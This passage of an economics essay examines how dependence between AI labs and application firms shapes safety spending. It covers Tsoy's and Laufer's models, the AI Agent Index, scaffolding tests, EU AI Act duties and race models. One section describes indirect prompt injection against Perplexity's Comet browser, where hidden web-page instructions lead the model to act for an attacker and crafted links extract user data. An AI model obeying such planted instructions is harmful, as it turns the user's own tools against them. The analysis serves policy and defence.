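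Suppose instead that a product is only as safe as the weaker of the two firms' contributions. With the same revenue, costs and equal shares, each firm would contribute 0.5, which maximizes their combined profit and is what a single company would choose. If the developer stopped its safety work, the specialist could not meet any safety floor, and both firms would lose the product's revenue. The prediction of underspending is therefore much more convincing for risks that either firm could reduce than for risks that need work from both.

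The model also assumes that the specialist can see how safe the developer's AI model is and can only make it safer. Hopkins and colleagues point out that poor communication between firms can let a flaw in a model update spread to many products. A specialist that didn't notice the developer's cuts might add its usual 0.5 and fall short of the floor. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards, so a specialist could undo safety work that the developer had paid for.

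Per-token pricing can give a lab less reason to invest in safety than equal shares would. If better testing lets the medical software company charge hospitals more, but doctors write the same number of notes, the lab sells no extra tokens and receives none of the extra revenue. The lab could still have reason to invest in order to avoid lawsuits or damage to its reputation.

The developer in the economic model sells no application of its own. An integrated supplier keeps all the revenue from its own application, which gives it another reason to make the underlying AI model safe. Suppose the developer also sold an application in a separate market and earned 2 from it for each unit of safety. With the 1 it receives from its share of the specialist's revenue, it would earn 3 per unit and would raise the AI model's safety to 1.5. The specialist would also benefit from the safer model.

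If the supplier's own application competes with the specialist's, the supplier has another reason to spend less on making the model it sells safe. A specialist that has to spend heavily on safety may raise its price or drop out, and its customers may then move to the supplier's product. The supplier could also put safeguards into its own application but leave them out of the model it sells, so rival application firms would have to build similar safeguards themselves.

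## The case that competition among dependent firms raises safety spending

Two application firms can rent the same model and have very different accident records. The firm with fewer accidents pays less in fines and loses fewer customers, so it earns more per sale. Competition could therefore push both firms to make the rented model safer, even if neither cares about safety for its own sake. The supplier could profit too, because firms should be willing to pay more for a model that needs less safety work.

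Tsoy turns this argument into a mathematical model with one supplier and several competing application firms. In Tsoy's example, travel agencies use chatbots to answer customers' questions. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The agency can reduce such mistakes by training the chatbot on more examples or paying the supplier to do so.

### What each firm decides

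The supplier first decides how much safety data to train its model on. Each firm then negotiates an access fee with the supplier and, after that, decides how much safety data of its own to add. Finally, the firms decide how much to sell, and prices adjust until customers buy it all.

With slightly changed symbols, each sale costs a firm

a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

Here k is the firm's own safety data and n is the supplier's, with the model's original safety counted as one unit. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, shrinks the supplier's contribution because the supplier's data is less relevant to any one firm's work. The term a covers ordinary production costs and the cost of accidents that training can't prevent. The remaining accident costs depend on b and fall as data accumulates, at a speed set by the learning exponent β. If β is 1, doubling the data halves these remaining costs.

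A firm adds data until another unit costs more than it brings in. This gives

k = max(0, T − n^ρ), where T = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

λ is the cost of a unit of the firm's data, and A is the profit the firm loses if each of its sales costs one unit more. The firm tops up the supplier's contribution until the total reaches the firm's target, T, so when the supplier contributes more, the firm contributes less by the same amount. This is free-riding, but it doesn't make the product less safe. If the supplier alone contributes more than T, the firm adds nothing and the total rises above T.

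### Firms aim higher than their industry would like

A firm's target depends on how many firms compete (N), how similar their products are (γ, from 0 to 1) and how much each firm sells (Q):

A = 2(2 + γ(N − 2))Q / ((2 − γ)(2 + γ(N − 1)))

If the supplier and all the firms coordinated to maximise their joint profit, they would replace A with 2Q/(2 + γ(N − 1)). To maximise welfare, which Tsoy defines as joint profit plus what customers gain from buying the products, they would replace it with (3 + γ(N − 1))Q/(2 + γ(N − 1)). With five firms and a similarity of 0.8, A is 1.41Q, compared with 0.38Q for maximising joint profit and 1.19Q for maximising welfare.

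To see where the differences come from, suppose each firm makes a million sales and one firm's safety work cuts its accident costs by a cent per sale.

| Who is affected | Change |
|---|---|
| The firm that did the safety work | +$14,100 |
| Its four competitors together | −$10,300 |
| All five firms | +$3,800 |
| Customers | +$8,100 |
| Firms and customers together | +$11,900 |

The firm saves $10,000 on its existing sales and also gains by taking customers from its competitors. It ignores their losses, so it responds to the $14,100, while an industry maximising its joint profit would respond to the $3,800. When β is 1, the target rises with the square root of these amounts. Each firm's target is therefore about 1.9 times the level that maximises industry profit and about 1.09 times the level that maximises Tsoy's measure of welfare.

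The first comparison holds whenever the firms' products compete at all, but the second depends on the market. With only two firms and the same product similarity, the target is about 6% below the welfare level.

### More competitors can still mean less safety

Firms can exceed the industry's preferred level of safety even as competition lowers the level they choose. The table applies Tsoy's formulas to markets of different sizes, with similarity still at 0.8 and the target of five competing firms set to 100.

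| Number of firms | Each firm's target | Best for industry profit | Best for Tsoy's welfare measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 125 | 97 | 134 |
| 5 | 100 | 52 | 92 |
| 10 | 78 | 30 | 67 |

As the market grows from two firms to ten, each firm's target falls by more than a third, but the industry's preferred level falls faster, so the target goes from 1.3 to 2.6 times that level. Tsoy says the target falls because competition cuts profits, leaving firms less able to invest. In the formulas, the fall comes mainly from each firm's lower sales. Safety data costs the same however many customers a firm has, so a firm with fewer customers gets less from it.

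These figures are the amounts of safety data behind each product. Ten firms that each reach 78 would spend more in total than five that each reach 100, but they would duplicate much of their work and every product would be less safe.

Closer competition has a similar effect up to a point. With five firms, the target falls from about 136 when their products are almost unrelated to 100 when similarity reaches 0.8. It rises very slightly after that, because similar products make it easier to win customers from a competitor. More firms also give the supplier more reason to invest, since one improvement helps all of them. In a large enough market, the supplier does all the safety work, and further entry then makes products safer.

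### Harm that the firms don't pay for

Tsoy's main welfare measure counts an accident only through the firm's losses, such as a fine or a damaged reputation, and leaves out direct harm to customers. The result that firms slightly exceed the welfare level therefore doesn't show that they spend enough on safety.

An appendix to the paper adds customers' uncompensated harm. If this harm falls with safety data in the same way as the firms' own accident costs, the conclusion reverses in the five-firm example once the harm exceeds about 22% of those costs. If the harm equals the firms' costs, the best level of safety data is about 125, but the firms still stop at 100.

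The appendix also describes an opposing effect. Safety work lowers the firm's cost per sale, so the firm sells more. If much of the harm comes from accidents that training can't prevent, the extra sales lead to more of those accidents. Tsoy concludes that counting harm to customers raises the best level of safety spending when training can prevent most of the harm, but may not otherwise.

The firms' incentive also depends on whether anyone holds them responsible. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that harms can be hard to trace to particular design choices, and that developers, application builders, deployers and users share responsibility for them. If this lets firms escape half of their avoidable accident costs, their target falls by about 29%.

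### Why the supplier may do too little

Until its own data exceeds the firms' target, the supplier's most profitable amount of safety data is

n = (Nσρλ/λₚ)^(1/(1−ρ))

A unit of data costs the supplier λₚ, and σ is the share it collects of each dollar that its work saves a firm. If this formula would take it past the target, a different one applies, because the firms no longer have any data costs to save and gain only from having fewer accidents:

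n = (NσρβbA/λₚ)^(1/(1+ρβ))

Suppose a batch of safety data costs a firm $10,000, and the supplier can generate a batch for $500. Each of the five firms aims for 100 batches, ρ is 0.5, and the supplier and each firm split the gains from a deal equally. If the firms pay a fixed fee, the supplier collects 625 batches. These are worth 25 of a firm's own batches (the square root of 625), so each firm adds 75 of its own to reach its target.

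| | Supplier's contribution | Added by each firm | Total per product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token fees | 18 | 82 | 100 |
| Fixed fees | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| Supplier maximises joint profit, firms keep their targets | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Everyone maximises joint profit | 50 | 2 | 52 |

In this example, the industry's total profit would be higher if the supplier did more safety work and the firms did less. To raise its contribution from 25 to 50, the supplier would have to spend about $940,000 more. The five firms would save $1.25 million, but the supplier would recover only half of that through higher fees. It would lose about $310,000, and the firms would gain $625,000.

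The firms could afford to make up the supplier's loss, but each negotiates separately, after the supplier has paid for the work. No firm has a reason to pay extra for an improvement that its competitors will also receive. Tsoy describes this as a collective-action problem and suggests that a regulator could subsidise the supplier's safety work, funded partly by taxes on the firms that benefit.

Requiring the supplier to contribute 50 would also solve it, but the products would be no safer because each firm would cut its own work to 50. In Tsoy's model, an audit of the supplier makes products safer only if it requires more than the firms' own target.

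### How the type of fee changes safety work

Under Tsoy's fixed fees, a firm pays the supplier's computing cost for each token plus a lump sum. Under per-token fees, the supplier profits by charging more per token. Each sale then costs the firm more, so it also loses customers to its competitors. In the example, every dollar of profit the supplier earns this way costs the firm about $1.41. When they split the gains equally, the firm gives up 50 cents of each dollar it saves, but the supplier receives only about 35 cents. The supplier therefore has less reason to make the model safer than under fixed fees.

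Fixed fees raise the supplier's contribution from 18 to 25 in the example, but total safety stays at 100, so they save the industry money without preventing more accidents than per-token fees do. If the supplier could generate a batch for $100 instead of $500, it would contribute 89 under per-token fees and the firms would add the remaining 11. Under fixed fees, it would contribute 108 and the firms would add nothing, so total safety would rise from 100 to 108.

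Labs usually charge per token, which in this model is worse for their safety work than a fixed fee. However, if a lab also sells applications, a fixed fee could encourage it to serve competing applications badly, as in Besanson's model.

### Why Tsoy finds no backfiring

A weak safety floor on application firms backfires in the model by Laufer and colleagues but not in Tsoy's. In Tsoy's model, a floor below the safety level the firms already target has no effect, and a higher one makes products safer. Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier model's quadratic costs and its lack of downstream competition and direct bargaining over fees. Competition probably doesn't explain the difference, because a weak floor would have no effect in Tsoy's model even if the firms sold unrelated products.

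How application firms respond to their supplier matters more. The specialist in the earlier model makes up for missing safety work only when a floor forces it to. Tsoy's firms already make up any shortfall without one, so a weak floor gives the supplier nothing new to exploit. This explanation fails if the supplier does all the safety work, because the firms then have no shortfall to make up.

The timing of payment can prevent backfiring in that case too. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the developer's share of revenue is fixed before anyone does safety work, so the developer keeps its full share even if the specialist has to spend heavily to meet a floor. In Tsoy's model, the supplier negotiates its fee after doing its own safety work. The fee depends on what the firm will have left after paying for the remaining safety work, so a supplier that leaves more of it to the firm gets a lower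 fee.

Changing only the payment rule in the earlier model is enough to stop the floor from backfiring. Revenue is still 2 per unit of safety and the cost factors are still 1, but the developer now collects half of the specialist's surplus as a fixed fee after doing its own safety work. Without a floor, the developer contributes 0.5 and the specialist adds 1, for a total of 1.5. The specialist's surplus is 2, so the fee is 1. With a floor of 1.4, the developer would save 0.25 by stopping its safety work, but the specialist's surplus would fall to 0.84 and the fee to 0.42, so the developer does better to continue.

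Strict floors can still be a problem in Tsoy's model. If a rule required 120 batches in the fixed-fee example, each firm would spend another $200,000 but gain only about $45,000 from fewer accidents, because its competitors would become safer too. A strict enough rule could make firms stop using AI or could drive the supplier out of the market.

Researchers could tell the two models apart by observing what application firms do when a supplier changes its safeguards. Suppose the supplier's contribution falls from 25 to 15. Tsoy's firms would raise their own from 75 to 85 and keep their accident rates the same, whereas the specialist in the model by Laufer and colleagues would add no more than before, and accidents would rise. Testing this would require an update that changed a model's safeguards but little else, and data on application firms' safety budgets and accidents before and after it.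 Researchers could also check whether suppliers cut their safety work after a weak floor takes effect, which only Laufer and colleagues predict.

### Who pays for accidents

Tsoy's main model assumes that only application firms pay for accidents. This is a simplification, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says that product-liability rules are hard to apply to the provider of a defective model. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive may change that. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) explains that, under the directive, companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, so a victim can claim the full amount from any one of them.

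In an extension of Tsoy's model, moving part of the existing liability to the supplier changes neither safety spending nor anyone's profit. The supplier charges higher access fees to cover its new costs. This result requires each firm and the supplier to negotiate over the firm's safety work as well as the fee, which could be difficult if the supplier can't check that work.

New liability can raise or lower safety spending. It raises the cost of accidents that training can prevent, which encourages safety work. It also makes the business less profitable, so firms sell less and have less to gain from safety. The first effect is larger when training can prevent most accidents.

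### What the model leaves out

Tsoy's model assumes that firms keep the full benefit of their own safety work, but some safety work also helps competitors. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) assumes that this is true of checking AI systems' output. Each company pays the full cost of its own checking, but everyone can use the precedents, tools and safety knowledge it creates, so companies do too little of it.

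If Tsoy's model is changed so that everything one firm learns is immediately available to the other four, the five firms together collect only about 52 batches, although 117 would maximise their joint profit. Tsoy's result is therefore more convincing for private customer data than for published tests or shared tools.

Safety work also takes no time in the model. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study two firms that choose when to release an AI product, and compare their choices with the same benchmark of joint profit. If being first wins a larger share of the market, competition can make both firms release too early. This is more likely when their technologies share the same risks, as applications built on the same AI model would. But a firm may also wait for a competitor to find out whether the technology is safe. Competition could therefore lead firms to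 collect more safety data than would maximize their joint profit and still release their products too soon.

The paper covers frequent, smaller errors that become rarer with more training data, and excludes catastrophic risk. It assumes that safety training never makes a model less useful, that regulators enforce their rules perfectly, and that access to AI changes firms' costs too little to drive a competitor out of the market.

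All firms in the main model are identical. In an appendix where firms differ, those with more sales have higher safety data targets. With β at 1 and other things equal, a firm that sells twice as much as another aims for about 41% more safety data. A small application firm could therefore offer a less safe product than a large competitor using the same model.

Tsoy argues that having several suppliers would mostly lower access fees without changing safety spending, as long as switching suppliers has some cost. If so, a firm that depends heavily on its supplier pays more for access but has the same safety target. But Tsoy argues this only briefly and assumes the supplier's bargaining power stays constant. A supplier with less bargaining power would collect a smaller share of the firms' savings and do less safety work.

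### When the supplier sells applications too

No published model of AI supply chains appears to combine safety spending with a supplier that competes against its buyers. Besanson models a supplier that sells applications, but the main model has no safety spending. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* has one provider and two competing firms that choose prices and fine-tuning data. Xu and colleagues merge a developer with an application firm to study openness and the effort of adapting a model. Older economic research on product liability, or on platforms that sell their own goods, may offer a better starting point.

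In Tsoy's example too, the supplier would have more reason to do safety work if it sold its own application. If it ran one on the model while charging the five firms fixed fees, it would keep all of the savings from its own application and half of the five firms' savings, so its most profitable contribution would rise from 25 to 35.

This works because the other firms still do whatever safety work they need to reach their targets. The supplier's extra work reduces what they spend on data but leaves their accident rates unchanged, so it doesn't help them win customers. If the supplier did all the safety work, any further improvement would also lower its competitors' accident costs, and its own application could lose customers to them.

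## What application firms and their suppliers actually do about safety

No application firm appears to publish how much it spends on safety, and general surveys of AI spending don't report it separately. In March 2026, for example, the Atlanta Fed (2026), part of the US central bank, asked firms for a single total covering AI software, subscriptions, hardware, training and IT support, so the answers don't show how much went to testing or safeguards.

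Researchers have to infer safety spending from indirect signs. A published evaluation shows that a firm tested its product and was willing to share the results, but not what the tests cost. A safety policy is weak evidence of spending because it costs little to write. The number of reported incidents depends on how hard outsiders look, so a popular product may have more reports than an obscure one that is less safe. Testing by an outside company is better evidence of spending, since it takes money or staff time, but it may cover only ordinary software security.

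*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. It found that awareness of the risks had grown and more firms used toolkits and guidelines, but many practitioners still lacked training and support from their employers. Most of the studies relied on interviews, which can show how a team works day to day and whether it feels short of resources, but not what its employer spends.

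### The 2025 AI Agent Index

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public record of individual products. It covers AI agents, which are systems that choose and use tools to carry out tasks with little supervision. Staufer and colleagues selected 30 agents from 95 candidates. Each agent had to handle a range of tasks, be available to the public and be usable without programming. It also had to attract heavy public interest or come from a developer that was worth at least $1 billion, belonged to certain industry groups or had signed certain safety commitments.

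These rules favour large companies and exclude specialised products, including coding-only tools such as GitHub Copilot. The Index therefore provides little information about the market where dependence on the labs is easiest to see.

Almost all of the 30 agents rely on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. Only the frontier labs and Chinese developers run their own models. Nine agents let customers choose among models from several suppliers.

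For each of 30 agents, the researchers looked for eight kinds of safety information, such as safeguards, test results and known incidents, as of the end of 2025. They found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no results from their own safety tests, and the researchers could document outside testing for only three agents, all made by Anthropic or OpenAI.

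Testing the model alone can miss faults in the agent built around it. Of the 13 agents with the most autonomy, only four had published safety evaluations of the agent itself, according to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*. All four (ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use) come from labs that train their own models. The count may be too high. The entry for Claude Code cites a section on agent misuse in the safety report for a model, Claude Opus 4.5, and a case study in the same paper lists only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use as having a dedicated report.

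It's hard to tell whether disclosure is improving. The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), covered 67 systems. Under 10% of their developers gave information about safety evaluations, according to the Center for AI Policy. In the new edition, developers disclosed some internal safety results for five of the 30 agents (17%). But the new edition selected more prominent products, whose developers probably disclose more.

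### Why silence is weak evidence of neglect

A firm can spend money on safety and publish almost nothing about it. HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, uses a protective layer called PurpleLlama for its Breeze agents, and PacketLabs tested how easily an attacker could break in. HubSpot published neither the test's methods nor its results. Other firms may do similar work without mentioning it, or show the results only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. Staufer and colleagues used only public information and acknowledge that they could have missed internal tests. They gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30.

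Most large companies also say little about AI. Just Capital (2026) checked 1,002 of the largest US-based companies for nine kinds of AI disclosure, including effects on workers and local communities. It found none at 498 companies and only one at another 244. The main reporting standards cover only material information, meaning information important enough to affect investors' decisions, so they may not cover a modest safety budget (Partnership on AI, *AI Disclosure Recommendations*, 2026). Private companies, which include most startups, can avoid many of the US disclosure rules (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, 2025).

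A firm's silence about safety is still some evidence that it lacks good results, because it would usually gain by publishing them. Nine of the 30 agents had published capability scores, but many of those nine had no comparable safety results. Staufer called this imbalance "a weaker form of safety washing" in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*.

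### Firms that rent compared with firms that train

No study appears to compare the safety spending of firms that rent models with that of similar firms that train their own. The Index's case studies come closest. ChatGPT Agent and HubSpot Breeze both run on OpenAI's models, so differences between them come mostly from what each company built around the model. Comet, a web browser from the AI search company Perplexity, can click and type for the user.

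| | ChatGPT Agent | HubSpot Breeze | Perplexity Comet |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's approval | Needed for sensitive steps such as checkout | Required by default, but automatic tasks can run without it | None once a task starts |
| Limits on damage | Separate virtual computer with restricted network access | Works mainly on the customer's own data and tools | None documented beyond defences against malicious instructions |
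| Published safety tests of the agent | Yes | Penetration test, no results | None found |

OpenAI discloses the most of the three, but this doesn't show that using another company's model makes a firm spend less on safety. The labs face more public scrutiny, and they study catastrophic risks that HubSpot has little reason to test for. Training its own model doesn't guarantee that a firm will disclose more, since Moonshot AI had public information in only one of the eight safety fields. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest grade among the developers it assessed and gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, which also train their own models.

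The content of application firms' safety disclosures is better evidence of their incentives than the amount they disclose. Sellers of business software mostly treat safety as data security and compliance with recognised standards, which their customers can check before they buy. This fits Tsoy's argument that firms work to avoid losses they would bear themselves. They do less, at least publicly, for people who aren't their customers. For 21 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no default practice of telling people they were dealing with an AI. Business platforms generally left that duty to the customer.

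Platforms for building agents also tend to make safeguards optional and leave customers to set them up. In the pessimists' models, a lab and an application firm each leave safety work to the other, but here the application firm can also leave it to a customer, who may know even less about the AI model.

Surveys of AI startups give the optimists some support. Bessen, Impink and Seamans (2022) surveyed 225 startups in early 2021 for *Ethical AI Development* and found that 58% had ethical AI principles. Startups that shared data with large technology firms were more likely to have principles and to take costly steps to follow them. Among all the startups with principles, 28% had dropped training data and 9% had turned down business, according to a summary from Boston University. Impink (2024) used a later round with 376 startups for *The Role of Ethics in AI Startup Product Development* and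 found that those that took such steps tended to raise more venture capital afterwards. Having principles alone made no difference to funding.

The surveys can't show whether large partners pushed these startups to be more careful or chose startups that were already careful. They had response rates of only 6% and 8%, dealt mainly with bias and privacy, and covered data sharing rather than model rental. *The Cost of Ethical AI Development for AI Startups* (Bessen et al., 2022), the published version of the first survey, suggests that the costs of these ties and policies may create a trade-off between product competition and more ethical development.

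### What happens to safety inside a product

An application firm can affect how safely a rented model behaves without changing its weights. The software around the model, often called a scaffold, sets its instructions, divides up tasks and passes results between steps. Gringras (2026) tested six leading models directly and inside three scaffolds in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, and scored 60,112 answers for bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

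Two of the scaffolds, one that alternated reasoning with actions and one that put several agents to work on each question, each lowered the average safety score by only 0.8 percentage points. The third, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points. It split each question into parts, had separate copies of the model answer them, and combined the answers.

Some of that drop may come from the test rather than from less safe behaviour. Splitting a multiple-choice question usually removed its answer options, and Gringras found that switching to an open-ended format could move scores by about 5 to 20 points even without a scaffold. The drop is also an average, and the effect varied widely between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points but raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A much smaller test in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level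 Evaluation Alone* (2026) also found differences between models. One scaffold brought Claude Opus 4.7 to the top score on one measure but had no detectable effect on GPT-4o.

These results suggest that multi-homing requires more safety testing. A firm that spreads its work over three suppliers to reduce its dependence must test three combinations of model and scaffold, and must test again whenever it replaces a model. Skipping these tests makes it cheaper to switch suppliers, but the product may become less safe without anyone noticing.

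A scaffold can also improve safety. Gringras cites an experiment by Rosser and Foerster in which an automated search for safer multi-agent scaffolds raised safety by 79.4%. But Gringras's own tests don't cover dangerous actions such as deleting files or sending money, where the application's design probably matters most.

Fine-tuning can weaken the safeguards that the supplier trained into the model. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), which proposes a way to test applications for safety, cites a 2023 paper that, according to its title, found that fine-tuning compromises safety even when users don't intend it to. Labs may have improved their defences since then, but a buyer that fine-tunes a model still can't assume that the supplier's safety results apply to its own version.

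### What a supplier can require of its buyers

Some of a lab's safety work comes with the model. According to the Index, Anthropic trains Claude to recognise and refuse malicious instructions, so a coding startup that rents Claude gets some of that protection without paying for it separately. Claude Code asks for permission before it edits files or runs commands, and can confine commands to a restricted part of the computer. These protections are part of the application, not the model, so a competing coding tool has to build its own.

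A lab can also set rules in its usage policy. Anthropic's policy forbids using Claude to convince people that they are talking to a human, which implies that an application may not hide that it is an AI. But the missing information on 21 agents suggests that outsiders often can't check whether application firms follow such rules.

A supplier's licence terms can change a buyer's behaviour without visible enforcement. JPMorgan removed Claude from the tools available to its Hong Kong staff because Anthropic's licence excludes use in Greater China, according to Fortune's *AI's free-for-all phase may be coming to an end* (2026). Goldman Sachs had made a similar decision. The rule is unrelated to product safety, however. Large banks also have compliance departments that read contracts closely, and a startup may be less careful, especially if it thinks its supplier won't notice a breach.

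Every API request passes through servers run by the supplier or by a cloud company that hosts the model, so software there can search for signs of misuse, block a request or flag an account for review. This works best when the harm is visible in the text, as when someone asks for help writing malware. Distillation is harder to catch because each request can look ordinary. Anthropic linked the fraudulent accounts that it blamed on Chinese developers only after those accounts had collected millions of exchanges.

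OpenAI typically adds custom contracts to its standard terms for large partners. When it gave notice to Cursor, it said these contracts make sure that partners comply with its terms and that the integration "provides for safety at scale", but it did not explain what they require. In principle, a contract could require a buyer to run certain tests, report incidents or keep a human in charge of risky actions, and let the supplier end the contract if the buyer fails to do so. The threat of termination is strongest against a firm that would lose a lot by switching suppliers. Dependence can therefore raise a buyer's safety spending if the supplier uses its power to require safety measures.

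A supplier's safeguards can replace a buyer's spending on risks that look the same in every product. A firm that makes a recipe app probably doesn't need its own filter for questions about explosives. But if a firm's app summarises doctors' notes and a summary leaves out an allergy, the lab's monitoring software is unlikely to flag the omission, even though the lab may have processed both the note and the summary. The lab also can't see whether a doctor reviewed the summary before anyone acted on it.

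*Measuring What Matters* recommends that application firms test their own products, but warns that this could shift the burden away from the labs. It therefore says these tests should add to the labs' evaluations, not replace them.

### Who is responsible in law

European law divides responsibility in roughly the same way. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains that under the EU AI Act, the lab keeps the duties for the model, while the company that builds it into a product takes on the duties for the finished system. Article 53, which has applied since 2 August 2025, requires labs to keep up-to-date technical documentation for the companies that build on their models. This documentation could help those companies decide which risks they still have to test for.

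Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a company that turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on all the duties of one. The high-risk category includes many tools for hiring and education. The provider must also have a written agreement with its suppliers about the information and technical access it needs.

The Act's high-risk duties won't apply until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system, because an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, the Act demands more of the labs than of most firms that build on their models. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, this is closer to a floor on the developer alone than to floors on both firms. A floor on the developer alone doesn't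 backfire in their simplest example.

An application firm that modifies a model takes on the duties of a model provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, that means more than 10²⁵. The Commission expects few current modifications to reach this level, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

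A firm that does cross the threshold is usually responsible only for its own modification. But if the original model is one of the most powerful, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, the firm must meet all the duties for that class, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

Computing power is a poor measure of damage to safeguards, since fine-tuning might weaken a model's refusals with a tiny fraction of the computing power used in the original training. But the one-third threshold is only a guide to the underlying test, which, according to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A regulator could argue that removing safeguards does this, but a firm that stays far below the threshold will probably assume that the rule doesn't apply to it.

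Who pays for harm can depend more on the contract between supplier and buyer than on their duties to prevent it. Suppose an application firm pays a lab $50,000 a year under a contract that caps the lab's liability at one year's fees, a common arrangement in software. If a fault in the model causes $2 million of damage, the firm can recover at most $50,000 from the lab and has to pay the rest itself, unless its insurance covers the loss. A victim who has no contract with the lab may still be able to sue it directly. Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026) reports that American plaintiffs and government agencies have brought cases against AI developers over allegedly biased hiring systems and over products that allegedly led to violence, suicide and addiction.

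### The flaws in Perplexity's browser

In 2025 security researchers found several ways to use Comet to attack its users. In one attack, called indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a web page. When the user asks Comet to summarise the page, the browser passes the page's text to the model along with the request. The model may then follow the hidden instructions as if they came from the user, and the browser carries them out. In another attack, a specially written link extracted data from services the user had connected to Comet.

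Both the model's developer and Perplexity could have reduced the risk. The developer could train the model to ignore commands in web pages, which would protect every application that uses it. But no model ignores every such command, so the application also has to limit what a successful attack can do. Perplexity controlled which accounts Comet could reach and whether it had to ask before acting. OpenAI's agent asked for approval before sensitive steps, but Comet did not. Perplexity was therefore better placed to prevent serious harm, although it couldn't have fixed the model's weakness by itself. It has since published research on defences against these attacks, but Staufer and colleagues found no published safety evaluation of Comet.

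Competition helped expose the flaws in Comet. One of the reports the Index cites came from Brave, which makes a rival browser, and another from LayerX, which sells browser security. Both companies had a commercial reason to look for flaws and publish them.

Staufer and colleagues don't say whether criminals used the flaws or who paid for any damage. Perplexity would have had to repair Comet. A user whose data was stolen would have suffered the first loss and then had to prove a claim against somebody. A supplier that charged per token would have earned its usual fee on the requests that carried out the attack.

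## Whether dependence slows or speeds the race among frontier labs

When a company rents a frontier model instead of training its own, there are fewer labs in the race. The leading lab may then have a longer lead, which it can use for safety work. But the company's payments help fund labs' next models and make winning the race more valuable. If the company switches to whichever model is newest and best, each lab has a reason to release first.

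Dependence can slow the race in some ways while speeding it in others. Researchers have built several mathematical models of the race, but none of those discussed here appears to include application firms that make their own decisions, so any conclusions about dependence drawn from these models are inferences.

### When a potential racer rents instead

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − e if another team does, where e, called enmity, measures how much worse losing is than winning.

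Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. To overtake, the second team has to choose a safety level just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's level. Overtaking is then worth about s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The leader chooses the highest safety level that doesn't tempt the second team to overtake, which is where these two amounts are equal:

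s = Δ/e

If Δ is larger than e, the leader can afford full safety.

In an example with three firms, capabilities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and enmity is 0.8. The leader is only 0.1 ahead, so it chooses a safety level of 0.125, and the chance of disaster is 87.5%. If the second firm rents a model and stops racing, the leader only has to stay ahead of the third. Its margin grows to 0.4 and its safety level rises to 0.5. The table shows variations on this example.

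| | Margin over closest rival | Closest rival's enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three firms race | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.13 | 87% |
| Second firm rents | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Third firm rents | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.13 | 87% |
| Second firm rents, third improves to 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.19 | 81% |
| Second firm races but profits if the leader wins | 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 75% |

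Nothing changes when the third firm drops out, or when an application firm that could never have afforded to train a frontier model depends on a lab's model instead. Even a model from Apple might not have come close enough to the leaders to matter. Losing a serious competitor usually matters less than in this example. If the firms' capabilities were drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the leader's margin over the runner-up would average 0.25 with three firms and 0.33 with two.

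Selling access can also help a firm that stays in the race. In the fourth row, the third firm catches up, perhaps through distillation or a partnership with an application firm, such as SpaceX's with Cursor. This cancels most of the benefit of the second firm leaving.

The last row shows how commercial ties could make a race safer without reducing the number of competitors. Google competes with Anthropic but also owns shares in it and earns money by selling Claude through Google Cloud. A competitor that profits from the leader's success has less reason to take risks to overtake it.

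Renting models has not stopped Meta and Microsoft, two of the companies with the most money to train their own, from developing alternatives. They spent billions of dollars on Anthropic's technology but have recently been pushing their staff to use tools developed in-house, according to Hindustan Times' *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026). These tools may be far from the frontier.

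### How much the number of labs matters

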